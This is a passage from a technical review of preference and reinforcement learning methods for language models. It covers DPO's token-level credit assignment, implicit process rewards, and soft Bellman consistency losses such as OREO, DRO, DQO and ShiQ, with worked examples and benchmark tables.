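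But the two sentences in a pair usually follow different text, and most of them end before the answer does, so the values at their ends don't drop out. Li and colleagues justify the pairing by treating β as zero in the rest of the answer, which ignores what the other sentences contributed. The loss is easier to defend if the scores already reflect how good each sentence was compared with the alternatives, as the regret model assumes. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the method's win rate was about one point higher than DPO's for both models they tested, with a margin of error of about two points.

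## Does a DPO-trained model know which tokens earned the preference?

A person who prefers one answer to another gives a single judgement about hundreds of tokens. Credit assignment means working out which of those tokens deserve credit or blame. Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO does this to some extent, because it always fits the optimal advantages of some reward, and each advantage scores one token. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) list "no credit assignment" among DPO's weaknesses. Their method, OREO, trains a value network alongside the policy and enforces the soft Bellman equation at every token. They argue that DPO enforces only the sum of that equation over a whole answer, so its loss does not constrain how the sum is divided among tokens.

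Both groups derive DPO from the same equation, but they disagree about what the derivation implies for a model trained on real data.

### What the comparisons settle

The DPO loss depends on an answer's tokens only through the sum of their log-ratios. Each gradient step therefore pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer with equal weight, and pushes down every token in the rejected one in the same way. If the two answers begin with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel. After the first difference, a decisive error gets the same weight as a harmless comma.

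Suppose that in the two-token example people compare only AA with BA, and prefer AA 73% of the time. The table shows the token scores of three policies that predict this rate exactly.

| Policy | Opening A | Opening B | A after A | A after B | AA minus BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the opening | 0.380 | −0.620 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Credits the second token | 0 | 0 | 0.380 | −0.620 | 1 |
| Optimal policy | 0.194 | −0.240 | 0.566 | 0 | 1 |

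More comparisons narrow down which policies fit the data. People who compare AA with AB prefer AA 88% of the time, but the first policy predicts 50% and the second predicts 73%. If people also compare BA with BB and choose each equally often, only the optimal policy fits all the data. Unlimited comparisons covering every answer determine the policy and therefore every token's score, so Rafailov and colleagues are right in that case.

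Real datasets are far from this limit. A typical one has tens of thousands of pairs, and few of them differ by only one token. Any useful division of credit among tokens has to come from how the network generalises. If invented numbers appear more often in rejected summaries than in chosen ones, the training updates to the probabilities of ordinary words will mostly cancel across the dataset, while the updates for invented numbers will add up. Whether this happens reliably is an empirical question.

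### The altered salary summary

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant who had asked for a salary of 38k to 45k was offered 38k for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both false details stood out, and the log-ratios of the other tokens barely changed. In two more examples in an appendix, a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that were not in the original posts also stand out.

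These three illustrations don't show how often the scores miss an error or flag a correct word. Rafailov and colleagues describe them as qualitative and call for a larger study. Increased confidence could also explain the scores. Subtracting the reference policy's log-probability adjusts for how unusual a word is, but a model that has merely become more confident than its reference will still give unlikely words a negative log-ratio. A stricter test would include details that are surprising but true.

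### Searching with the scores

If DPO has learned the optimal policy, the best continuation is the most probable one. Beam search looks for it by repeatedly extending partial answers by one token and keeping a fixed number of the most probable ones. Because it discards candidates before they are finished, it works better with a model that can score unfinished text accurately.

Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on 256 held-out prompts with DPO models trained at three values of β. GPT-4 compared each generated summary with the preferred summary in the dataset. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. With more than five, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer, even though GPT-4 tends to favour length. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation of the implicit reward.

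The gain at five beams is weaker evidence for credit assignment than it looks, because beam search ranks text by its total log-probability. That total combines the implicit reward with the log-probability the reference policy assigns to the text. Running the same search on the reference policy would show how much of the gain came from preference training.

Other methods use the token scores of a small tuned model to steer a larger one. They multiply the larger model's probability of each possible next token by a power of the ratio π/π_ref computed from the small model and its reference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this amounts to adding the small model's advantages. Only differences in score between possible next tokens matter, so the unknown constants in the logits don't affect the result.

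### A trained value network for comparison

OREO's value network explicitly estimates the soft value of a partial solution, so changes in its estimate can be compared with the changes implied by the policy's running total of log-ratios. The policy in this comparison is OREO's own, not a DPO-trained model.

In a school-level problem, one candidate for the next step was the incorrect "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80". The explicit value fell from 0.816 to 0.385 at this step. The log-ratios moved much less, though they still favoured the correct step. In a harder competition problem, the value network favoured the correct step but the log-ratios did not.

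The two estimates would be equal if the soft Bellman equation held exactly, so the gap means training did not fully enforce it. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the policy is less expressive than the value network. The policy uses a single linear layer to score all possible next tokens from one internal summary of the text so far, while the value network processes the new step before evaluating it.

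The choice of β probably contributes too. OREO used β = 0.03, so matching a drop of 0.431 would require a log probability ratio of −0.431/0.03 = −14.4. The policy would have to make the wrong step about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference policy does. A language model is unlikely to move that far in only a few passes over the data, with an added penalty for departing from its reference.

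The case study therefore suggests that log-ratios can be a poor way to spot errors even when the loss acts on every token, but it provides little direct evidence about DPO. In a more relevant ablation, a variant of OREO whose policy loss constrains only the total for a whole answer, as DPO's does, did worse on mathematics than the version that constrains every token. However, this variant fits known outcomes with a squared error, so it reproduces only one feature of DPO.

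### Training on the tokens that score highest

If DPO's token scores are informative, they should help train another model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) test this in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* with a method called SePO. They train a small "oracle" model with DPO and score every token in a preference dataset by the oracle's log-ratio. They then keep the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen answer and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected answer, and train a second, often larger model on only those tokens. The loss raises the average log-probability of the tokens kept from chosen answers relative to those kept from rejected answers, and it uses no reference policy.

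The oracles had about a billion parameters and learned from 61,135 comparisons. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates in per cent. SimPO, a variant of DPO, is the closest comparison because it also averages log-probabilities and drops the reference policy, though it uses every token.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
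| Pythia 6.9B | 4.2 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 4.6 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 12.0 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 15.5 |

SePO comes first in every row, mostly by small margins. The experiments that made the oracle worse are stronger evidence that its scores aren't noise, because if they were, its quality would hardly matter. When the oracle had trained on less than 40% of the comparisons, the TinyLLaMA policy ended up worse than before training. The thresholds were 50% for the 7B policy and 70% for the 13B policy. Oracle size also mattered. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, the 6.9B Pythia policy's win rate was 9 points higher with a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle than with a 70-million-parameter one.

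Raising the selection rate above 30% for TinyLLaMA, or 50% for the larger models, brought little further benefit. The scores seem to identify tokens that training can skip, and skipping them can even help when the data are poor. On an older, weaker dataset, DPO lowered the 13B model's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%.

SePO is weaker on mathematics and coding, where it beat all the alternatives in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning. One might have expected token scores to be especially useful in these tasks, where a few decisive tokens matter most.

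Token-level DPO (TDPO) addresses a different problem, despite its similar name. It limits how far the policy can drift from the reference policy by controlling the Kullback-Leibler divergence at each token. Li and colleagues, who were proposing 2D-DPO as an alternative, found that TDPO had a lower win rate on Arena-Hard than ordinary DPO with two models (25.9% against 29.4%, and 23.4% against 25.9%).

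### Step scores without step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution, and training one normally requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd produces these labels automatically by sampling completions from each step, so a ten-step solution needs 80 completions at eight per step.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost. They train a model to judge whole solutions, with β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward, and then use each step's own log-ratio as its score. They prove that the running total after step t equals

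β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference policy could complete the solution from that point. The proof is short. For a complete solution, exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging over completions cancels the reference policy's probability of each completion, the trained model's probabilities of the completions sum to one, and the ratio for the partial solution is all that remains.

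This result holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own reward for complete solutions, so if that reward is wrong, the step scores will be too. Yuan and colleagues also show that the running total lies between the average and the maximum reward of the possible completions. They argue that this makes it more accurate than Math-Shepherd's labels, which estimate one or the other. But the bounds concern the learned reward and don't show that it is accurate.

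The result doesn't depend on the DPO loss. If the correct final answer is known, ordinary classification also works, and it doesn't need pairs. The model assigns each solution y a probability σ(r(y)) of being correct and trains on whether it was.

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, and the researchers trained copies of the model on them. They then used each copy to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three models, each either identical to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or a different size. They picked the solution whose worst step scored highest. The table gives the average accuracy of these choices and each copy's accuracy when it solved problems itself. KTO and NCA are two other losses that can use the same log-ratio.

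| Training loss | Accuracy when choosing solutions (%) | Accuracy when solving problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Classification | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |

Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same problems, averaged 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation as the classification version. A solution picked without any scorer was correct 39.1% of the time on average. The original model's plain log-probabilities therefore account for more than half of the improvement to 50.4%. That model had already been trained on preferences elsewhere.

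Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training did not help. Yuan and colleagues caution that this does not show step labels are useless, because the labels were noisy and the team may have used them poorly.

The right-hand column is harder to reconcile with the theory. If a model's log-ratios were the optimal advantages for correctness, the model would also be the best policy for the chosen β. Yet the DPO model was the worst at solving problems even though it was the best at scoring solutions, and its accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. Scoring only requires a model to rank solutions other models wrote, but to solve a problem it has to get every token right itself, including in situations its training data never covered. Good rankings are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the optimal advantages.

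### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) avoids this problem by keeping the scorer separate from the policy. Its method, PRIME, uses a log-ratio model as the scorer, which supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the final answers. The scorer learns to classify solutions by these marks, and its log-ratios give each token a reward. The policy update combines the token rewards with the marks, comparing each solution with the average of the others.

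PRIME skips the separate stage of training a reward model in advance. It uses DPO's formula for the reward, but it is more complex than DPO because it needs a second network to supply rewards. That network keeps training on the policy's latest solutions.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved average results on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the same model after supervised training. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of that model's training data. Neither comparison shows how much the token scores contributed, because the policy also learned from the checker's marks.

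In their survey of post-training methods, Wang and colleagues describe an objection raised in the work on PURE, a rival method. Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards of all later steps, so errors in the step scores accumulate, and a policy can learn to produce steps that receive undeservedly high scores.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that carry out tasks in several steps, such as shopping on a simulated website. It trains the scorer with a DPO-style loss on pairs of attempts at the same task, using the previous version of the policy as the reference. This also works when outcomes have more than two grades, whereas PRIME requires outcomes to be either success or failure. The loss still constrains only the total score for an attempt, so dividing the credit among the actions again depends on generalisation.

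### Tests against labelled steps

A scorer can choose the best of several solutions without knowing where the bad ones went wrong. ProcessBench directly tests whether it can locate errors. The scorer must identify the first wrong step in a solution or judge that every step is right. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

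Step labels do seem to matter here. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for a process reward model trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark. Pseudo-labels are a common substitute for annotation, and one method described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) derives them from whether the final answer is correct. This technique differs from reading off log-ratios, but both are meant to recover information about steps from outcomes.

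Explicit process reward models also do poorly at this task. *GPRM* (2026) reports that Skywork-PRM-7B has an F1 of 70.8 on school-level problems but only 21.0 on the hardest set, while o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model prompted to act as a judge, averages 87.9 over all four sets. *PRMBench* (2025), which has 83,456 step labels across 6,216 samples, also finds that existing process reward models are only partly able to detect errors.

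Researchers could use the same labels to test the claim about DPO more directly than with coloured summaries. They would score each step by a DPO-trained model's log-ratio and check how often the first labelled error receives the lowest score. Repeating the test with the reference policy's log-probabilities would show whether preference training had added any information about errors beyond which steps are unusual.

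## How do soft Bellman consistency losses train multi-step reasoning?

Soft Bellman consistency losses train on a known reward, usually a checker's mark for a correct final answer. They use the same equation as preference fitting, which links reward, policy and soft value. DPO and inverse preference learning use this equation to recover an unknown reward, while consistency losses are used to fit a policy and a value function that satisfy it for the known reward.

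The training data are recorded solutions with their grades, and the solutions don't have to come in pairs. This helps with hard problems, where a model may fail nineteen times out of twenty, leaving only one success to pair with the failures.

### Path consistency learning

For text, the soft Bellman equation can be written as

V(s) − V(s′) = r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) studied a version with an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy. They proved that the optimal policy and its soft values satisfy the equation for every action, including bad ones. Conversely, they proved that a policy and a value function that satisfy it for every state and action must be optimal.

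For text, the converse has a short proof. Rearranging the equation gives π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s))/β). These probabilities must sum to one, which requires V(s) to be the soft value computed from the rewards and the values one token later. A finished answer has a value of zero, so working backwards from the end determines every value, and therefore the policy.

The difference between the two sides of the consistency equation can therefore serve as a training loss. Path consistency learning squares this difference and adjusts the policy and value function together to reduce it. It sums the equation over several steps, so that the values of the intermediate states cancel and a reward can influence decisions made well before it.

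The method can learn from behaviour from any source because the equation also holds after a mistake. In the two-token example, the answer AB earns 0, although the best penalised return after an opening A is 1.434. The second token has an optimal log-ratio of −1.434, and subtracting this from the reward gives the correct value, 0 − (−1.434) = 1.434. Ordinary Q-learning has no log-ratio term, and Nachum and colleagues point out that its multi-step versions are unsound because the rewards that follow a poor action don't show what the best action would have earned.

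Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. Suppose again that a web search leads to a page worth 3 or a page worth 1 with equal probability. Even with a perfect policy and values, the violation is +1 half the time and -1 the other half. It averages zero, but its square averages 1, so training may distort a correct solution to reduce the loss. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which Q-learning shares. It doesn't arise when a model only appends tokens to a text.

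The experiments on path consistency learning used a synthetic decision tree and small programming-like tasks, such as copying a string or adding base-three numbers. The method roughly matched A3C, a standard method that trains on data from its current policy, on some of the easier tasks and clearly beat it on the harder additions. It beat a version of deep Q-learning on every task. Adding ten expert recordings to the stored data, and always giving them the highest replay priority, considerably improved results on the hardest tasks. The loss needed no correction to use these recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a follow-up, Trust-PCL, that replaced the entropy bonus with relative entropy. This change brings the equation closer to the one used for language models.

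### OREO's two losses

OREO, from Wang and colleagues, applies path consistency to a language model. Its policy and value network train on solutions that earn 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. For each token t of a recorded solution, the violation is

C_t = V(s_t) − R_t + β Σ_{i≥t} log(π(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)),

where R_t is the reward from token t onwards. With a single mark at the end, R_t is the same for every token.

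The value loss is the average of C_t² over the solution's tokens. Minimizing it moves V(s_t) towards the reward minus the penalties on the recorded tokens that follow.

The policy loss squares the same violation, but each C_t may change only the probability of token t. A stop-gradient enforces this by treating the log-ratios of later tokens as constants when the gradient is computed, so each token gets one gradient contribution of comparable scale. Without it, all 300 violations in a 300-token solution would contribute to the last token's gradient, but only one would contribute to the first token's.

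OREO also adds a small multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy to stabilise training. The equation already contains the β penalty, so this extra term moves the solution slightly away from the exact optimum.

### The order in which tokens improve

Suppose the four two-token answers appear equally often in the training data, and the policy starts equal to the reference policy. All log-ratios are then zero, and the value network fits the average return, which is 1 before the first token and after either choice of first token. The violation is 1 − 2 = −1 for AA and 1 − 0 = +1 for AB. Training raises a token's probability when the violation is negative and lowers it when the violation is positive.

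The table leaves out the extra stabilising term and shows the violation at each token as training proceeds.

| Policy | V(start) | V after A | Opening A | Opening B | A after A | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 1 | −1 in AA, +1 in AB | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Second token correct | 1.217 | 1.434 | −0.217 | +0.217 | 0 | 0 |
| Both tokens correct | 1.240 | 1.434 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

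At first, AA raises the probability of an opening A and AB lowers it by the same amount, so only the second token's probabilities change. As the policy gets better at choosing the second token, the value after A rises from 1 to 1.434. An opening A then looks better than an opening B, and its probability starts to rise. The value network thus passes credit from the end of the answer back to the first token.

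Wang and colleagues also tested two variants. The step-level variant treats each line or sentence of reasoning as one action, so the policy loss needs accurate values only where steps begin. The answer-level variant applies the policy loss only at the first state, using the log-ratio of the whole answer.

In the second row of the table, the answer-level variant's total violation is −0.217 for both AA and AB, so it pushes up the probability of every token in both answers, including the second tokens, whose probabilities are already correct. A and B can't both become more likely after the same first token, and the net effect is to pull the choice between them back towards an even split. The token-level loss doesn't change that choice because its violation there is zero.

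### What DPO enforces

Setting t = 0 and requiring C_0 = 0 gives

total reward = V(start) + β × (sum of all log-ratios).

For a 300-token solution, the soft Bellman equation gives 300 consistency conditions, one starting at each token. DPO uses only the condition that starts at the first token, taken as a difference between two answers, which is why Wang and colleagues say it does not assign credit.

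But the other 299 conditions don't exclude any policy that satisfies the first one on all the recorded answers. For any such policy, we can set the value of each unfinished text to V(start) plus β times the sum of the log-ratios so far. If the only reward comes at the end, all the other conditions then hold. The token-level and answer-level losses therefore have the same perfect solutions when every text has its own adjustable number.

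Any advantage of the token-level loss has to come from the training process and from generalisation. By training on thousands of problems, a value network can learn that a certain kind of partial solution tends to fail, and apply this to text it has never seen. It can also stop the policy from changing tokens that are already right. These benefits depend on the network's accuracy, so they need experimental support.

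### OREO's results in 2024

For the smaller mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the researchers sampled ten solutions to each training problem. They tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. For ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, they trained a model with about two billion parameters. In rejection sampling, the simplest baseline, the model imitates only its own correct solutions. KTO, like OREO, learns from unpaired answers. The table gives accuracy or success rates in per cent.

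| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |

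OREO scores highest in every column of the table. On mathematics, it leads the best alternative by about two points, but the table doesn't report variation across training runs. Its lead is larger on unseen household tasks, where it succeeds on 106 of 134, compared with 93 for DPO. On seen household tasks, it succeeds on two more out of 140 than rejection sampling.

The step-level variant did about as well as the token-level one, and slightly better on GSM8K. The answer-level variant did worse, which is the most direct evidence that enforcing the equation at intermediate points helps, since the variants are otherwise similar. The researchers also repeated the cycle of sampling and training three times. OREO kept improving, while rejection sampling had nearly stopped improving by the third round, perhaps because it can't learn from new kinds of failure.

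After training, the value network can guide a search. The model keeps B partial solutions, writes B possible next steps for each, and keeps the B results with the highest values. On 500 MATH problems, searching with B = 7 raised accuracy by 17.9% relative to ordinary decoding, from about 52% to about 61%. This takes a lot of computation, because the model writes 49 candidate steps for each step of the final solution. In ALFWorld, an agent can't undo its actions to try others, so it proposed several and took the one with the highest value. Most of the benefit came from the first five proposals. These gains are consistent with the case study of OREO's own policy, in which the value network detected errors better than the log-ratios did.

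### A loss for single rated answers

A few months before OREO, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, used the same equation for ordinary conversation. They observed that users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate one answer at a time, and that such ratings are far more plentiful than comparisons. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), treats the rating as the reward and the whole answer as a single action. Its loss is

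½ [r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²,

with a value network that estimates V(x) from the prompt. This is the squared violation from the first state, with a human rating in place of a checker's mark. It needs no reward model and makes no Bradley-Terry assumption.

The optimal policy and its soft value are provably the only solution with zero loss, provided that the distribution of recorded answers covers exactly the answers the reference policy can generate. The policy and the value network can be trained separately because minimizing the loss makes them consistent with each other.

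Ordinary policy-gradient training subtracts V from the reward only as a baseline, which reduces noise without changing the average update as long as the policy generates its own data. With recorded data, a wrong V changes the policy that training converges to. In the two-token example, the correct V(start) is 1.240 and the optimal policy writes AA 53% of the time. If we fix V at 0, the target log-ratios are 2, 0, 1 and 1, which no set of probabilities can satisfy. The policy that minimizes the loss then writes AA only 38% of the time.

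The experiments used T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. DRO was mainly compared with KTO, which avoids a value network by assuming that the normalising constant is the same for every prompt in a batch. With PaLM 2, a larger Google model, as the judge, DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. DRO beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons when the policy and value networks were separate, but in only 55.5% when they shared one network. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that one dataset and models of this size are limited evidence.

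Several later methods avoid learning the value. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that training a policy and a value together loses the simplicity and stability of fitting only a policy, and it computes the normalising constant exactly instead. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) and *ShiQ* (2025) also drop the value network. *DGRO* (2025) shows that DRO and the loss behind the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 are special cases of one formula, in which Kimi k1.5 replaces V(x) with the average reward of sampled answers. In the two-token example, that average is 1, while the correct value is 1.240.

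### Direct Q-function optimization

At about the same time as OREO, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, derived a similar method from a different starting point, soft actor-critic, which normally learns a Q-function, a value function and a policy. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) for the optimal policy, they removed the Q-network and computed Q from the value function and policy. The loss is then a squared Bellman error at every token. DRO is the special case in which the whole answer is one action.

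The DQO method makes two additions. One is a setting, λ, that controls how much each update relies on the value network. With λ = 1, the target is the solution's actual result minus the penalties, as in OREO. With a smaller λ, the target relies more on the network's estimates at the next few tokens. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.95 lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K from 64.5% to 60.2%. At λ = 0.95, the result's direct weight falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.006, over 100 tokens, so it has little direct effect on updates to the early part of the solution.

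The other addition is importance weighting. DQO multiplies each solution's loss by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), capped at e ≈ 2.7, so that training concentrates on solutions the current policy would write. Under the optimal policy of the two-token example, AA would get a weight of 2.14 and AB 0.29.

Ji and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each training problem and tested three models with 7 billion parameters. They had first trained one of these, based on Qwen2.5-Math, on long chains of reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH, using ordinary decoding, and on AIME 2024, a competition exam, averaged over 30 attempts per problem.

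| Method | MATH, Gemma | MATH, Qwen2 | MATH, long-reasoning model | AIME 2024, long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.0 | 53.7 | 58.6 | 14.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 21.7 | 57.5 | 71.4 | 23.1 |
| DPO | 23.2 | 58.7 | 68.2 | 17.4 |
| KTO | 18.6 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 15.6 |
| DRO | 24.6 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 17.0 |
| DQO | 24.9 | 59.1 | 74.2 | 25.3 |

DQO beats DRO by less than one point on the first two models and by more than seven on the third, which writes much longer solutions. We would expect this pattern if a single violation for the whole answer gives poor guidance when the answer is long. But rejection sampling, which uses no value network and ignores failures, comes within three points of DQO on the third model and beats both DPO and DRO.

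In the Gemma ablations, splitting the answer into tokens did not improve accuracy by itself. When the researchers removed the importance weights from the policy loss, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 58.7% or lower, below the 62.9% reached by DRO, whose original loss has no such weights.

DQO can also use rewards for intermediate steps. To create them, the researchers sampled 20 completions from points within each failed solution. They counted the text up to a point as sound if at least one completion from there succeeded. These rewards raised accuracy by about half a point on GSM8K and a third of a point on MATH, but the gain on MATH disappeared when answers were sampled randomly.

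In one solution with a false equation, the value network's estimate fell from 0.67 to 0.10 at the line with the error. Two lines later it had risen to 0.47, although the solution was still wrong. This example came from the training problems, so it doesn't show how accurate the network is on new ones.

A value network makes training slower. On eight graphics cards, training the two ordinary models took about 1 hour with rejection sampling, 4 with DPO, 6 with DRO and 8 with DQO. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) notes that OREO needs more computation as solutions get longer.

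### Attempts to reproduce the results

The closest thing to a replication of DQO comes from Wang and colleagues, who developed the competing method OREO. DQO's code was not public at the time, so they rebuilt it and trained it on the same data and 1.5-billion-parameter model as OREO. DQO scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, compared with 77.3% and 52.5% for OREO. On MATH, DQO barely beat DPO, which scored 49.2% in their tests.

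The theory doesn't easily explain this gap. According to the researchers, DQO without importance weights or the λ setting is equivalent to token-level OREO without the stop-gradient and the extra stabilising term. Either these details matter a great deal, or each team tuned its own method better. Ji and colleagues tried five values of β for DQO and DRO but only two for DPO.

The simple baselines also rank differently in the two papers. Rejection sampling beats DPO on GSM8K in the OREO experiments, but DPO beats rejection sampling on Gemma, 63.5% to 53.6%. A small lead on one model is therefore poor evidence that a method will lead on another.

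### Training on stale solutions

In 2024, the main attraction of these losses was that developers could train on a fixed dataset without generating new text. They have since also become useful in large-scale reinforcement learning, where even supposedly online methods learn from stale data because the machines that generate solutions often run an older copy of the policy than the one being trained. The common remedy is to reweight the data by importance ratios, but these become erratic when the two copies differ a lot.

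*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) returns to the idea behind path consistency with a method called AGRO. The optimal policy satisfies the same condition on every possible answer, so AGRO can use one loss for both fresh and old data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) places A*-PO in the same trend as OREO. A*-PO estimates the optimal value before training begins, then fits the policy by regression with only one new answer per prompt.

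*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and Guo, 2026) presents OAPL, a method that trains on the optimal advantage and accepts stale data without correcting for it. On competition mathematics, OAPL outperformed an importance-weighted version of GRPO, a widely used online method that compares each solution with others to the same problem. It also matched DeepCoder, a public coding model, while using a third as many generated solutions. Training still worked when the policy that wrote the solutions was more than 400 updates behind the one being trained.

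OAPL's success without importance weights seems to contradict the DQO ablation. In theory the weights are unnecessary, because a policy that satisfies the equation on every answer satisfies it under any weighting. In practice a network doesn't satisfy the equation exactly, and the weights affect which answers it fits best. Whether they help can therefore depend on the model, the data and the rest of the loss. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) offers another explanation for why training can succeed without them. It finds that such losses set cautious targets for solutions with large positive advantages, which stops a few lucky samples from dominating an update.

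No choice of weights can supply solutions missing from the data. The uniqueness proof for DRO assumes that the recordings cover everything the reference policy might write, and the guarantees in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) also depend on coverage conditions. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that offline training is a strong alternative to online training for mathematics, but recommends it mainly for models that already perform well. A weak model's recordings may contain no correct solution to a hard problem, in which case the consistency violation gives the policy no correct solution to move towards.

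## Can a language model's logits be trained as Q-values without a value network?

OREO and DQO both train a value network alongside the policy, which uses memory and slows training. In principle a language model doesn't need one, because if its logits are soft Q-values, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials (the log-sum-exp) is the soft value of the text so far. One network then supplies the policy, the Q-function and the value function.

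Researchers call losses of this kind value-based. Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO instead raise the probability of answers that score better than expected. The label isn't used consistently. *TPPO* (2026) also calls PPO value-based because PPO learns a value function. Value-based losses still need a reward for each answer, from a checker or a reward model.

### What pretraining leaves out

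Let z(s,a) be the raw logit of token a after text s, and L(s) the log-sum-exp of all the logits after s. Pretraining, like DPO, fits only the probabilities, so L(s) can be any number. A Bellman loss depends on L(s) because it compares the value of one text with the value of the next. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that pretrained logits are already soft Q-values, but the reward behind them is one that explains the training text, and it doesn't indicate whether a calculation is right.

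Logits are on a different scale from rewards. The soft value is β times the log-sum-exp of the logits, so with β = 0.1, a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to a difference of 10 in logits.

Another obstacle is that the score reaches early tokens slowly when a checker scores only finished answers. A loss that links each token to the next passes the score back one token per update. If each partial answer had its own adjustable logits, a 300-token answer would need 300 updates before the score affected the first token.

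### ShiQ's changes of variables

*ShiQ*, from researchers mostly at the AI company Cohere, deals with these obstacles by rewriting the soft Bellman equation three times without changing the optimal policy. It starts from

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′).

The naive approach, letting the network output Q directly, would require a deployed system to run the reference model next to the trained one and keep track of β, because the optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β). Some methods accept a version of this requirement. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes one called Q♯, which learns a Q-function and adds it to a frozen model's logits during generation.

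ShiQ's first change is to let the network output z(s,a) = Q(s,a)/β + log π_ref(a|s). The equation becomes

βz(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + βL(s′),

where the last term is zero once the answer is finished. Converting z into probabilities in the usual way now gives the optimal policy, so ordinary decoding works and the difference in scale disappears.

The arbitrary constant is still a problem. In the two-token example, suppose the pretrained logits after an opening A are 5 and 5, which gives the required even split. To satisfy the new equation, they would have to be 1.307 and −0.693. Even if every reward were zero, both would have to be −0.693. The violation at the second token would then be 5.693, and training would change the network even though its policy is already optimal.

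The second change measures everything relative to the reference model:

β[z(s,a) − z_ref(s,a)] = r(s,a) + β[L(s′) − L_ref(s′)].

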